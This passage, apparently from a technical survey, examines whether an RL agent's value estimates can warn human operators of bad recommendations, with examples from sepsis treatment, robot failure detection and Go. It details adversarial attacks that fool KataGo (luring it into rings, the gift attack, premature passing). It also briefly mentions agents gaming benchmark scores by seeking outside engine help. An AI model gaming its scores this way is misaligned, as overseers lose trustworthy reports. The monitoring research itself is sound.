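| Number on the display | Average for a typical treatment | Average for the recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| One critic's estimate | 50 | 70 |
| Mean of two critics | 50 | 64 |
| Lower of two critics | 44 | 60 |
| One critic chooses, the other's estimate appears | 50 | 50 |

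In the third row, the agent recommends the treatment with the highest of the 25 lower estimates. These estimates are generally too low, but the estimate for the treatment recommended to the operator is too high.

The table covers a single decision, but TD3 uses the lower estimate in every training target, so a downward error can also build up over many steps. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) describes this underestimation and an earlier remedy that mixes the lower estimate with the average of the two. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) instead subtracts a multiple of the critic's estimated uncertainty from the target. It proves that a large enough multiple prevents overestimation, but that multiple has to cover the most uncertain action in the most uncertain state, so it will be larger than necessary almost everywhere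 else.

### Penalties for actions missing from the data

An agent that can practise will sometimes try an overrated action and find out that it disappoints. An agent that learns only from hospital records can't do this, so it may keep recommending a treatment that clinicians almost never gave. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by adding a penalty to the critic's training. The critic minimises

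α × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions) + ½ × average squared gap between Q and its target

The first part lowers the values of actions the policy tends to choose and raises the values of actions in the records. As *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, the second part keeps the values of common actions close to the data, so the penalty mostly affects unfamiliar ones.

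If the critic stores a separate value for each state and action, and there is no sampling error, each update lowers the value of action a by

α × (π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the agent picks the action and β(a|s) is the share of similar cases in which clinicians chose it. Suppose the agent always picks treatment A, clinicians gave it to 5% of similar patients, and α = 0.01. The penalty is 0.01 × (20 − 1) = 0.19, so the bar falls from 0.64 to 0.45 and the predicted survival from 82% to about 73%. If clinicians had given treatment A half the time, the penalty would be only 0.01. Penalties from later steps come on top of this.

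The method works well for control. Kumar and colleagues report that it often achieved two to five times the final return of earlier methods. They also prove that if α is large enough, the policy's estimated value is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. An operator could therefore treat the estimate as a floor, and a display could label it "at least 73%". Without that label, treatment A would look worse than a surgeon's operation with a 75% chance of survival, even though treatment A's true figure might be 82%.

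Van der Laan and Kallus's recalibration also works on a conservative critic, but it can't distinguish a good, rare treatment from a mediocre, common one if their value estimates are equal.

### Shrinkage towards a prior

Smith and Winkler propose a different remedy, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". Before looking at the estimates, the analyst writes down a prior, which is a distribution of plausible true values. If the prior is normal with mean m and variance τ², and an estimate has error variance σ², the adjusted value is

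m + (τ²/(τ² + σ²)) × (estimate − m)

The more uncertain an estimate is, the further it moves toward m. For the first patient from earlier, treatment A had a value of 0.64 (interval 0.34 to 0.94) and treatment B had a value of 0.62 (interval 0.58 to 0.66). With a prior mean m of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10, A's value falls to 0.54 while B's stays at about 0.62, so the agent would now recommend B.

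If the prior and the error variances are right, choosing the highest adjusted value creates no further bias, because each adjusted value is the average true value given the estimates, and the agent's choice depends only on those estimates. In the example with 25 equally good treatments, an analyst who knew they were equally good would set τ to zero and show 50 for each.

Analysts rarely know this. Some readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online explanation of the method, objected that it isn't clear which prior to use and that the adjusted values are still only estimates. If the prior is too wide, for example, the formula shrinks the estimates too little and part of the bias remains. The formula also corrects only errors that average to zero. *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (2025) distinguishes such noise from systematic bias in a group of critics.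 The adjustment would not remove a bias that bootstrapping has spread to all of them.

Still, shrinkage seems better suited to a display than taking the lower of two critics or penalising rare actions. Shrinkage is meant to make the estimate as accurate as possible, whereas the other two methods are meant to improve the agent's behaviour, even if they make its estimates too low.

### Why control and display need different estimates

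Developers usually judge these methods by the reward the agent collects, which can improve without its value estimates becoming accurate. In a small grid world, van Hasselt found that Double Q-learning learned clearly better policies than Q-learning, but after 10,000 steps Double Q-learning's estimate for the starting state was not much closer to the true value of 0.36.

A critic with biased value estimates sometimes trains a better agent than an unbiased one. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) reports that replacing overestimation with underestimation doesn't always help, so it takes the minimum over an adjustable number of estimates. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) finds that overestimation helps in some environments and underestimation in others, and offers an adjustable mixture. If developers set the mixture to maximise reward,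 the value shown to an operator could be too high for one task and too low for the next, and nothing on the screen would indicate which.

Current agents still depend on the corrections, so removing them wouldn't solve the problem. The algorithm in *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) discards the largest values from its training targets, and it performed substantially worse without this step. The errors that remain in recent systems can also be very large, as they were for Lin and colleagues' humanoid.

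A better approach would be to give the display its own critic, which plays no part in choosing actions. After training the agent, the developer would fix its policy and estimate the policy's returns from new data. The data need to be new because errors in the old data helped determine which actions the policy chooses. The critic would also average over the policy's actions instead of taking a maximum. An experiment in *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) supports averaging. The experiment added mean-zero noise to the estimates inside the training targets. The values settled above the optimum when the target used a maximum, but the noise had little effect when the target averaged over the policy's actions.

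In a hospital, new data would be scarcest for treatments that clinicians rarely give, so a separate critic's estimates would be least certain when the agent recommends one of those treatments.

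## Discrimination: whether a low estimate marks a bad recommendation

Suppose a hospital display shows the correct chance of survival under each recommended treatment. A very sick patient has a 30% chance under the recommended treatment, which is the best available. A healthier patient has an 85% chance under the recommended treatment but would have 95% under another. An operator who questions only recommendations with values below 50% will question the best treatment for the first patient and accept a worse one for the second.

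### Bad situations and bad recommendations

Regret is the value lost by taking an action other than the best one. If Q* is the true value of an action when the best possible decisions follow it, then

Q*(recommended action) = Q*(best action) − regret

The very sick patient's value is 30 = 30 − 0, and the healthier patient's is 85 = 95 − 10. A low value can therefore come from a bad situation or from a bad recommendation. In intensive care, the best achievable outcome probably varies much more between patients than the regret does, so the displayed value will mostly reflect how sick the patient is.

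The agent can't report the regret separately, because it always recommends the action with its highest estimate. For the healthier patient, the critic's estimate for the better treatment must have been below 85%, perhaps 80%. Showing the bars for all treatments wouldn't help, because the better treatment's bar would be shorter than the recommended one's.

A critic's estimates can show regret in decisions that a person or another system made. For example, a clinician may choose a treatment that the critic rates poorly, or a robot trained to copy people may act without using a critic. Most of the evidence that value estimates can detect bad decisions comes from cases like these.

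### The area under the ROC curve

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot safety, gives the standard definition. Researchers first decide which events the warning should catch. For any threshold, the true positive rate is the share of those events that trigger a warning, and the false positive rate is the share of all other cases that trigger one. Moving the threshold across its range traces the ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate.

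The area under this curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad case has a lower value than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. Only the order of the values matters, so adding ten points to every bar leaves the area unchanged.

Better calibration therefore doesn't guarantee better discrimination. When Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained a failure detector for the robot model UniVLA by bootstrapping, the detector's Brier score on unfamiliar tasks improved from 0.162 to 0.100, but the area fell from 0.68 to 0.64. However, across all the learned detectors they tested, lower Brier scores tended to go with larger areas.

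The choice of events can change the result completely. Suppose 100 sicker patients have a displayed value of 30%, 100 healthier patients have a displayed value of 85%, and a better treatment exists for 20 of the healthier patients and none of the sicker ones.

| Event to detect | Among patients at 30% | Among patients at 85% | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 70 | 15 | 0.78 |
| Bad recommendation | 0 | 20 | 0.22 |

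The same display predicts death fairly well but is worse than guessing at finding bad recommendations. For an operator, the area under the ROC curve should be calculated for bad recommendations. This requires knowing what the alternatives would have achieved, which is possible in a simulator but not in a hospital.

Most robot studies use a simpler event. *SAFE* (2025), which introduced a widely used failure detector, labels each run only by whether the robot completed its task. Even this label can mislead, because records don't distinguish a robot that failed from one that ran out of time and might have succeeded a minute later (Wang, Bowden and colleagues, 2026, *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation*).

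### Action gaps and critical states

The gap between the two highest estimates may be a better warning of a bad recommendation than the highest estimate alone. Suppose there are two treatments whose estimates have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 10 points, and nothing else favours either treatment.

| Gap on the display | Chance that the other treatment is better | Average loss from following the agent |
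|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 44% | 4.7 points |
| 20 points | 8% | 0.5 points |

A small gap is a useful warning here, and it works equally well for sick and healthy patients. It doesn't show which treatment is better, so it helps only operators who have other evidence. It also fails if the critic's errors are systematic. For example, a critic that badly overrates mild treatment can produce a wide gap in favour of a bad recommendation.

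Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, use a related quantity to find the situations where the choice of action matters most. They call a state critical if

maxₐ Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a) over all actions > t

where t is a threshold. The left side is the loss from acting at random instead of taking the action with the highest estimate. For the four treatments valued at 0.64, 0.62, 0.40 and 0.10, the average is 0.44 and the difference is 0.20. The state would be critical with a threshold of 0.15, even though the choice between the top two treatments hardly matters. The measure shows where a mistake could be expensive, which might help operators decide where to spend their attention, but it isn't evidence that the agent has made one.

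Huang and colleagues get a warning from the critic in another way, by showing people the states a robot treats as critical, and what it does in them, before they use it. People should later take control if the robot reaches a state that they consider critical but that wasn't represented in the set they saw. For example, a passenger might notice that a self-driving car's set includes pedestrians at crossings but nobody crossing elsewhere. Because this comparison relies on the person's own knowledge of the task, it can reveal an error that the critic's estimates wouldn't show.

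The researchers first tested the idea on 72 people recruited online, using the video game Pong. They built sets of critical states by hand, each with at most one error, and told a comparison group only that the policy won 95% of its games. People who saw the policy make a wrong move in a critical state trusted it significantly less than people who saw a faultless set. A missing or superfluous critical state had no significant effect on trust, although a missing state is supposed to prompt people to take control. Almost half of the people who saw the faultless set still took control in a critical state that the policy could handle.

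### Dead-end discovery

Fatemi and colleagues use value estimates to find treatments that doctors should avoid, without trying to identify the best one. They define a dead end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. Their method, dead-end discovery, trains two critics without discounting:

- The D-network gets a reward of −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise, so its values, Q_D, run from −1 to 0.
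- The R-network gets a reward of +1 when a patient recovers and 0 otherwise, so its values, Q_R, run from 0 to 1.

Because Q_D* assumes the best possible later care, −Q_D* is the minimum probability of death after the treatment. Fatemi and colleagues prove that it has three parts:

−Q_D*(s, a) = P_D + F_D + M_D

P_D is the probability that the treatment leads to a dead end, F_D is the probability of immediate death, and M_D is the probability that the patient avoids both but still dies later despite the best care. If these are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.15, no later decision can bring the risk of death below 30%. In a dead end, every treatment has a value of −1.

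A policy can therefore avoid dangerous treatments by choosing each treatment with probability no higher than 1 + Q_D*. If a treatment has an 80% chance of causing death or a dead end, the policy will choose it at most 20% of the time.

If the values were exact and every stay ended in death or recovery, Q_R* would equal 1 + Q_D* and the second critic would be redundant. Learned values contain errors, so Fatemi and colleagues use the second critic to check the first. They raise a red flag only when Q_D is below −0.25 and Q_R is below 0.75. To flag a patient's state instead of a treatment, they apply the same limits to the median value of the 25 possible treatments.

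They tested the flags on records that the critics had not trained on, from 2,660 sepsis patients who survived and 282 who died. The table gives the share of patients whose actual treatment had a red flag, among those with long enough records.

| Time before the end of the record | Patients who died | Patients who survived |
|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 24 hours | 12.2% | 0.6% |
| 8 hours | 13.4% | 0.6% |
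| 4 hours | 20.1% | 0.5% |

Flags are very rare among survivors, but most of the patients who died had no red flag even four hours before death. Overestimation may contribute to this pattern by pushing values above the limits, which reduces false alarms but increases misses.

These results show whether a flag predicts death, not whether the treatment was bad. A flag counts as correct if the patient died, even if no other treatment would have helped, and as a false alarm if the patient survived, even if the decision was poor. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that 12% of the treatments given a day before death reduced the patient's chances of survival, but this figure relies on the critics' own value estimates.

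The 151 patients with enough data before and after their first flag provide some evidence about alternative treatments. Survivors and non-survivors had similar estimated values before the flag, and the treatments they received had clearly lower estimated values than the fifth best of the 25. Part of that gap could be noise. If all 25 treatments were equally good and the errors were independent, the fifth-highest estimate would still be about 0.9 standard deviations above the average.

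The critics here estimate the value of treatments that clinicians chose, so they can find a gap between the chosen treatment and a better alternative. If an agent recommended the treatment with the highest Q_D, a Q_D below the limit would mean that every alternative was below it too, and the flag would identify a bad situation rather than a bad recommendation.

### Falls in value and unexpected rewards

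An operator can also watch how the estimate changes. Critics learn from the temporal-difference error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), which software can keep computing after training. If the critic is accurate, δ averages zero, so a large negative δ means that the step went worse than expected. An alarm based on δ avoids the main fault of a threshold on value, because it doesn't go off for a very sick patient whose chance of survival stays at 30%. But a fall in the estimate can come from bad luck as well as from a bad decision, and it appears only after the action.

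A fall in the estimate can reveal a bad recommendation if the critic overrated the recommended treatment, but not if it underrated the alternative. If the display showed 95% for a treatment whose true figure was 85%, the estimate should tend to fall as the patient's condition develops. In the healthier patient's case, the 85% was correct and the critic underrated the alternative, so the value will stay at 85% on average and the operator will never learn that a better treatment existed.

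A large error in either direction can also show that the agent's surroundings have changed. *DeepADMR* (2023) uses the temporal-difference error to monitor the routing of messages between mobile devices, since a large error suggests the next state or the reward differs from those in training. *Learning Retrospective Knowledge with Reverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares the reward collected so far with the total that is normal for the current state. In its example, a faulty engine makes a small drone use 2% extra battery on about half its steps, and the estimated probability of an anomaly becomes high after the fault begins. Such an alarm gives the operator a reason to doubt all the agent's estimates, including those that look good.

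### Detecting failing robots

The most direct recent tests of value estimates as warnings have been done on robots. A failing run is also closer to a bad recommendation in robotics than in intensive care, because a person can often take over from the robot and finish the task.

In individual runs, the warning can come early or late. *LaST0.5* (2026) describes a sudden drop in value as an accurate early warning of failure, based on plots of a few runs. In one run from *Motus2* (2026), the robot has to put a phone in a box and close the lid. Predicted progress peaks at 0.60 when the phone is inside and falls to −0.26 only after the robot has repeatedly failed to close the lid. Training data also affect the estimates. In *ROVE* (2026), a critic trained without examples of human recovery overestimated the value of a half-erased whiteboard.

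A low value on its own makes a poor alarm for robots. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, note that values often dip briefly while a robot makes contact, aligns a part or adjusts its grip. Their risk score therefore adds up recent shortfalls in progress:

risk = (1 − V) × discounted sum of (ε − ΔV) over recent steps

ΔV is the change in value at each step, and ε is the progress expected per step. *Causal-History Test-Time Scaling for Failure Recovery in Autoregressive World-Action Models* (2026) also waits for stagnation to persist. It counts consecutive steps without progress. It also tracks the time since progress last reached a new high, to catch a robot that moves back and forth.

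Deng and colleagues used their score to trigger an automatic recovery policy while robots learned five tasks. Human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6% of all steps, and the average success rate after training rose from 81% to 88%. This is encouraging, but the recovery policy may account for much of the improvement, and the comparison doesn't show how many alarms were correct.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured failure detection directly in *Progress Probes P^2*. Their probe is a linear formula that uses a robot model's internal activity to estimate what share of a task remains. They trained it only on successful runs, and it raises an alarm when the robot falls too far behind the usual schedule. On 600 simulated runs, half of them failures, the area under the curve was 0.91 for telling failed runs from successful ones and 0.79 for telling individual moments after a failure from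 normal moments.

They also compared the probe with other monitors, including the general model of task progress that Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained on over a million recordings. The table shows the share of failures each monitor had detected by each point in the run, with false alarms held at 5%.

| Monitor | 25% of the run | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
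| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| *SAFE*, version with memory | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| *Robometer* | 1% | 8% | 21% | 33% |
| *Robometer*, retrained on these tasks | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

The probe had an area under the curve of 0.91, but it had missed 81% of failures by the halfway point and never caught 36%. Some of the early misses may have occurred because the robots had not yet made a mistake.

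The probe's score also rises with time, even if the probe's estimate never changes, because the score is the estimated share of the task remaining minus the share that should remain. If failed runs last longer, this alone will separate them from successful ones. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues limit the problem by comparing runs only up to the length of the shortest run of each task.

On a real robot arm, the probe's area under the curve for individual moments was 0.78 overall, but it ranged from 0.92 for moving an open bag of sweets to 0.26 for pouring coffee beans. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that the pouring score was low because spilled beans are hard to see and spills can happen by chance after normal movements. But a probe trained only on other tasks scored 0.84 on pouring. Each task had only 20 runs, so the results for single tasks are probably unreliable.

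*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the situation from the recommendation. One part of its monitor estimates the risk of failure from the current camera images. Another also uses the robot's next proposed movements to predict the state they will lead to, and estimates the risk there. The table shows results for a robot model called OpenVLA in simulation. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raised no alarm.

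| Information used | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Current images | 0.744 |
| Current images and proposed movements | 0.764 |
| Alarm from either part | 0.770 |
| Movements replaced with those from another run | 0.665 |

Replacing the proposed movements reduces accuracy considerably, so the second part uses them. But the part that doesn't receive them is only two points less accurate, which suggests that most of the detectable risk was visible in the situation. With both parts, the first alarm in failed runs came on average 33% of the way through the run, down from 45%, counting a missed failure as 100%. On three real tasks, the combined monitor's balanced accuracy was 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.80 for picking up cubes and 0.90 for stacking plates.

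The monitor learned from the outcomes of whole runs, so these tests don't show whether it can distinguish a good action from a bad one in the same state. An experiment by Francis-Meretzki and colleagues gives better evidence. When their predictor was not confident of success, they sampled several actions from the policy, simulated one step of each and chose the one with the highest predicted success. This raised OpenVLA's success rate by 15%, so the predictor could identify better actions than the policy's first choice. But a robot that uses this search already carries out the action the predictor rates highest, so the predictor can no longer show the operator a better one.

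## When the agent and its value estimate are wrong together

A value estimate can warn operators of a bad recommendation only if the critic makes different mistakes from the policy. But the two usually learn from the same experience and rewards, and in many agents they are two outputs of one neural network. If a kind of situation is rare in that experience, both are likely to be wrong about it, and the operator sees a high value next to a bad recommendation.

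How much shared errors weaken the warning depends on s, the proportion of bad recommendations that come from them. Suppose a low value estimate flags none of these, but flags a fraction d of the other bad recommendations. The operator is then warned about (1 − s) × d of all bad recommendations. If d is 0.6, that is 48% when s is 0.2 and only 12% when s is 0.8.

Nobody knows s for most agents. Go is a good place to look for shared errors because Go programs estimate their chance of winning at every move, and researchers can later check those estimates against the game's result.

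### AlphaGo's mistake at move 79

According to Google DeepMind, AlphaGo's policy network selected the next move and its value network predicted the winner. The program also searched through possible continuations, using the value network to score the positions it reached. A wrong score could therefore lead AlphaGo to choose a bad move and also make that move look good in its value estimate.

In March 2016, AlphaGo won the first three games of a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In the fourth game it held a strong position until Lee played a surprising move 78. AlphaGo replied with a mistake, and Lee won by resignation after 180 moves, according to American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016).

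Demis Hassabis, who led the AlphaGo team, wrote in posts that NPR (2016) reported that the value network's output was around 70% at move 79, when AlphaGo made its mistake, and "dived" at move 87. AlphaGo played the odd-numbered moves, so it made three more moves after the mistake before the estimate fell.

An operator who could overrule AlphaGo would have needed a warning at move 79, but AlphaGo's value estimate showed a comfortable lead then. The estimate was correctly low at move 87, but AlphaGo never recovered.

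The 70% may have been reasonable for the position before AlphaGo replied. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that Redmond, a professional player, reviewed the game and concluded that Lee's move 78 didn't work. If he is right, AlphaGo had a good position and chose a bad move, which is the case a warning should catch.

Aja Huang of DeepMind suggested two possible causes in a talk that June, according to notes in the forum thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, started by wineandgolover. The right answer may have been too deep in the search, or the value network's training set may have contained too few similar positions. A later version played the position correctly, apparently after more training.

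### KataGo's win rate under attack

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, produced the same kind of failure thousands of times, so it is unlikely to be bad luck. They attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo has a single network with a policy output and a value output. The value output learns to predict who wins when KataGo plays itself. The policy output learns to imitate the results of a search that uses both outputs, so errors in the values can pass into the policy.

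The researchers trained an opponent by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move (roughly, the number of positions the search examines), a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The opponent loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring.

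KataGo typically predicted victory with over 99% confidence for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, gives the readings from one game:

| Move | KataGo's estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | under 1% |
| 254 | over 99% |
| 266 | under 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | under 1% |

The opponent captured the ring at move 273. An operator watching for a low value estimate would have seen one at move 250, but two KataGo turns later the estimate was back above 99%. Swings this large are a reason to distrust the estimate, but they began only about 25 moves before the capture.

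In another game, KataGo's estimate was above 90% by move 9. Its opponent began surrounding the ring at around move 74, and until move 189 KataGo could still have saved the stones and won by a huge margin. Even a player with a few months' experience might have found the saving moves. An operator would have had more than a hundred moves in which to choose an easy alternative, but no reason to intervene.

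More search helps to some extent, because it compares the estimate for the current position with estimates for later ones. An expert picked ten positions in which KataGo had its last chance to win. At the original 1,600 visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten, and at 500,000 visits it found a winning move in eight. But the estimates for later positions come from the same value output. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

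### Defended networks and newer games

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training. The new networks soon beat the original attacker, but Wang and colleagues retrained it, and it won 47% of games against a network from May 2023.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences, training new attackers against each. The table shows results with KataGo-style search at 65,536 visits per move.

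| Defence | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Extra training on hand-written ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | 42% |
| A different kind of network, a vision transformer | 78% |

All three attackers used variants of the ring. These figures count losses, so they show that the weakness remained, but not how confident each network was.

There is direct evidence that the policy and the value estimate fail together in another attack, the "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The attacker won 91% of games against a December 2023 network at 512 visits. KataGo's developer examined the network's raw outputs and called the error a blind spot of both policy and value, in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research. The result of the exchange depends on a rule against repeating a board position, but the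 network's predictions stayed the same when the developer changed the rule.

The problem apparently persists. In a live stream in August 2026, Ke Jie, a former opponent of AlphaGo, claimed that people can beat the best programs by playing deliberately senseless moves, even after giving the programs nine extra stones at the start (三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026)). This was a remark, not an experimental result, but one of Wang and colleagues had already beaten a top-ranked KataGo bot with the same handicap.

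An operator who reads a value estimate as a forecast will also be misled whenever the other people or programs involved behave differently from those in the agent's training. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, mostly by avoiding fights and building territory. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) put his chance of winning at 99% at the start of the deciding game. But KataGo had previously won overwhelmingly against professionals with this handicap, and most observers had expected Shin to lose the match. The 99% is probably his chance of winning if both sides play equally well from the start.

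### An accurate critic for the wrong objective

A critic can also predict its reward perfectly and still give a high value to something the operator would reject. Suppose the sepsis agent's reward depends on whether patients leave hospital alive, while the doctor cares about whether they are alive a month later:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves hospital alive (the number on the display) | 82% | 81% |
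| Alive a month later | 72% | 78% |

The displayed numbers are exactly right. The agent recommends treatment A because it gives the higher reward, but a fully informed doctor would choose treatment B. The error in the display, from the doctor's point of view, has two parts:

displayed value − value to the operator = (displayed value − expected reward) + (expected reward − value to the operator)

For treatment A, the first part is 0 and the second is 10, for a total of 10. Recalibration, double estimators and more data from the same hospital can reduce only the first part. The second part can arise even if the agent misreports nothing.

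Choosing the highest value makes the second part larger, for the same reason that it causes overestimation. Suppose 25 treatments are equally good after a month, but the gap between the two survival rates varies independently across treatments with a standard deviation of 3 points. A perfect critic would recommend the treatment with the largest gap, about 6 points above the average.

Language-model agents can face the same mismatch. *CheatBench* (2026), which tests whether agents game their scores, includes tasks in which an agent must win a chess or Go game against a strong program. The tasks are meant to test the agent's own play, but the instructions don't explicitly forbid help from another engine. A critic that had learned to predict wins would correctly assign a high value to getting that help.

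### Ensembles and their disagreement

An ensemble is a group of critics that estimate the same value. Developers can show the operator how much the critics disagree, as a sign that the estimate is unreliable. Disagreement can reveal errors caused by accidents of training that differ between critics, such as their random starting weights or the sample of data each one saw. But if all the critics share a gap in their data or learned from a wrong reward, they can agree on a wrong estimate.

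Suppose each critic's error has a shared part with a standard deviation of 8 points and an individual part with a standard deviation of 6, so its total error has a standard deviation of 10. Averaging five critics reduces this to √(8² + 6²/5), or about 8.4, and no number of critics can reduce it below 8. Disagreement among the critics reflects only the individual part, so if all five have learned the same mistake about rings of stones, they will all show 99%.

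Separately developed Go programs are a more demanding test than five copies of one critic. The attacker that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These low win rates overstate the programs' independence, because the attacker still planned as if its opponent were KataGo and kept mispredicting the other programs' moves. A human expert using the same strategy beat Leela Zero too, and other people have used it against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The vision transformer lost 2.5% of its games to the original attacker at 512 visits, but lost 78% at 65,536 visits after Tseng and colleagues adapted the attacker to it.

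Tseng and colleagues suspect that the common cause is self-play training, in which rings are rare. If so, the members of an ensemble need different kinds of experience, and different network designs aren't enough.

Different inputs may not be enough to prevent shared errors either. The two parts of the robot monitor *ReAP* (2026) use different inputs, but both learned from the outcomes of whole runs, and combining them was barely more accurate than using the better part alone.

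### A critic trained on separate data

Separate data can remove errors caused by gaps in the agent's own experience. An earlier attack by Wang and colleagues shows this most clearly. It tricked KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. In all 250 games played without search, KataGo's value output was above 99.5% after its last move, but KataGo won only 1.2% of the games. The attacker's own critic predicted that the attacker would win 98.6% of the time, and it won 98.8%.

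The attacker's network was much smaller than KataGo's, so size doesn't explain its accuracy. It had learned from games in which KataGo made this mistake, whereas KataGo had learned from games against itself. An operator watching the attacker's critic would have known that KataGo was about to lose.

But this critic could learn about the weakness only because somebody had already found it. Ordinary KataGo games contain almost no rings, so a separate critic trained on them would probably make the same errors. The defended networks have a similar problem, since training on one kind of ring left them vulnerable to others. To make a critic usefully independent of the agent, developers would need to search deliberately for situations where the agent fails, and the critic would be most reliable for the failures they had found.

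Data from elsewhere can also be too different from the robot's own tasks. Training on outside recordings made *Robometer* (2026) more independent of the robot's policy, but it caught less than half as many failures as it did after retraining on those tasks.

### A critic trained on the operator's objective

In the sepsis example, a second critic could learn from the same hospital records but use survival after a month as its reward. It would show 72% for treatment A and 78% for treatment B. This display can give a higher value to an action that the agent didn't recommend, which the agent's own critic can't do.

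A critic of this kind is independent of the agent's reward but still depends on its data. If the records contain few patients who received treatment A, both critics may be wrong about that treatment.

If a developer can write down the operator's objective, it would often be better to train the agent on it than to use it only for a second critic. But the agent would then choose whatever the new critic overrates, and the display would no longer be independent of the agent. Retraining is also sometimes impractical, for example because operators disagree about what matters or because a hospital can't change a vendor's agent. A second critic would then be useful as a check.

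Often nobody can write the objective down, so the critic has to learn it from what people do. In the robot-arm experiment by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), performance was much better when the critic's targets were lowered for poor movements before a takeover, so takeovers may contain information about what people object to. But the experiment didn't test whether operators could use the critic's value estimates as a warning.

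### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Software can measure how closely the current situation resembles the training data and warn the operator when the resemblance is weak. This check doesn't use the reward or the critic's estimate, so it can give a warning even when the policy and critic are both confidently wrong. It is a natural remedy for the second cause Huang suggested, too few similar positions.

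The KataGo games show how hard such a detector would be to use. The attacker plays strange, weak moves from the beginning, so the detector might well go off within the first ten moves. That is early enough, but it would probably also go off in games against ordinary beginners, which KataGo wins easily. The operator would learn that the value estimate was less reliable than usual, but not whether any particular move was bad.

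A more specific detector may be possible. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by only a stone or two, where only one position contained a complete ring. The difference left the best moves the same and barely affected the score, but it greatly changed the evaluations of many versions of KataGo. Inside the network, the difference in activity was concentrated in a few channels at one layer. Software could monitor those channels, or make small changes to a position that shouldn't matter and check whether the value estimate changes. But the researchers already knew that rings were the problem, and operators need warnings about weaknesses that nobody has found yet.

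A detector of unfamiliar positions would probably miss the gift attack. KataGo's developer notes that similar shapes are reasonably common in normal games, where they are harmless because the rule about repeated positions doesn't come into play. The network has learned from those cases to treat such shapes as harmless, even when the rule does apply.

Bhardwaj and colleagues' progress probe (2026), in effect a rough detector of abnormal robot runs, may have a similar weakness. It did worse than guessing when the robot poured coffee beans, possibly because spills can follow movements that look normal. A wrong reward is even harder to detect by looking for abnormal cases, because treatment A could be the wrong choice for a patient who resembles thousands of others in the records.

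## Success estimates and stated confidence in language-model agents

AlphaGo and KataGo compute a chance of winning as part of choosing a move. Many language-model agents compute nothing comparable while they work, so a developer who wants to show operators a number has to get it some other way. The options estimate different things:

| Source | What the number estimates |
|---|---|
| Value head | The expected reward if the model continues from the text so far |
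| Process reward model | Whether a step of reasoning is sound, or the chance that continuing from it leads to a correct answer |
| Token probabilities | How likely the model was to produce this exact text |
| Agreement among samples | How often the model gives the same answer when asked again |
| Stated confidence | Whatever the prompt asks for, such as the chance that this answer is correct |
| Probe | Whatever outcome the developer trained the probe to predict |

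A value head is an extra output that lets the language model act as its own critic during reinforcement learning. It comes closest to V, but some popular training methods don't use one. For example, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trains agents with GRPO, which runs the model several times on each task and compares each run with the group's average.

The other numbers can differ widely for a single piece of work. Suppose a coding agent fixes a certain bug in 30% of its attempts. Before it starts, the right forecast is 30%. If it then writes a patch that doesn't work, the chance that this patch is correct is zero, but a fresh attempt would still have a 30% chance of success. If the patch is 500 tokens long and the model gave each token a probability of 0.99, the probability of the whole text is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. Developers often correct for length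 by taking the 500th root, which gives 99%. If seven of ten fresh attempts contain the same mistake, their agreement is 70%.

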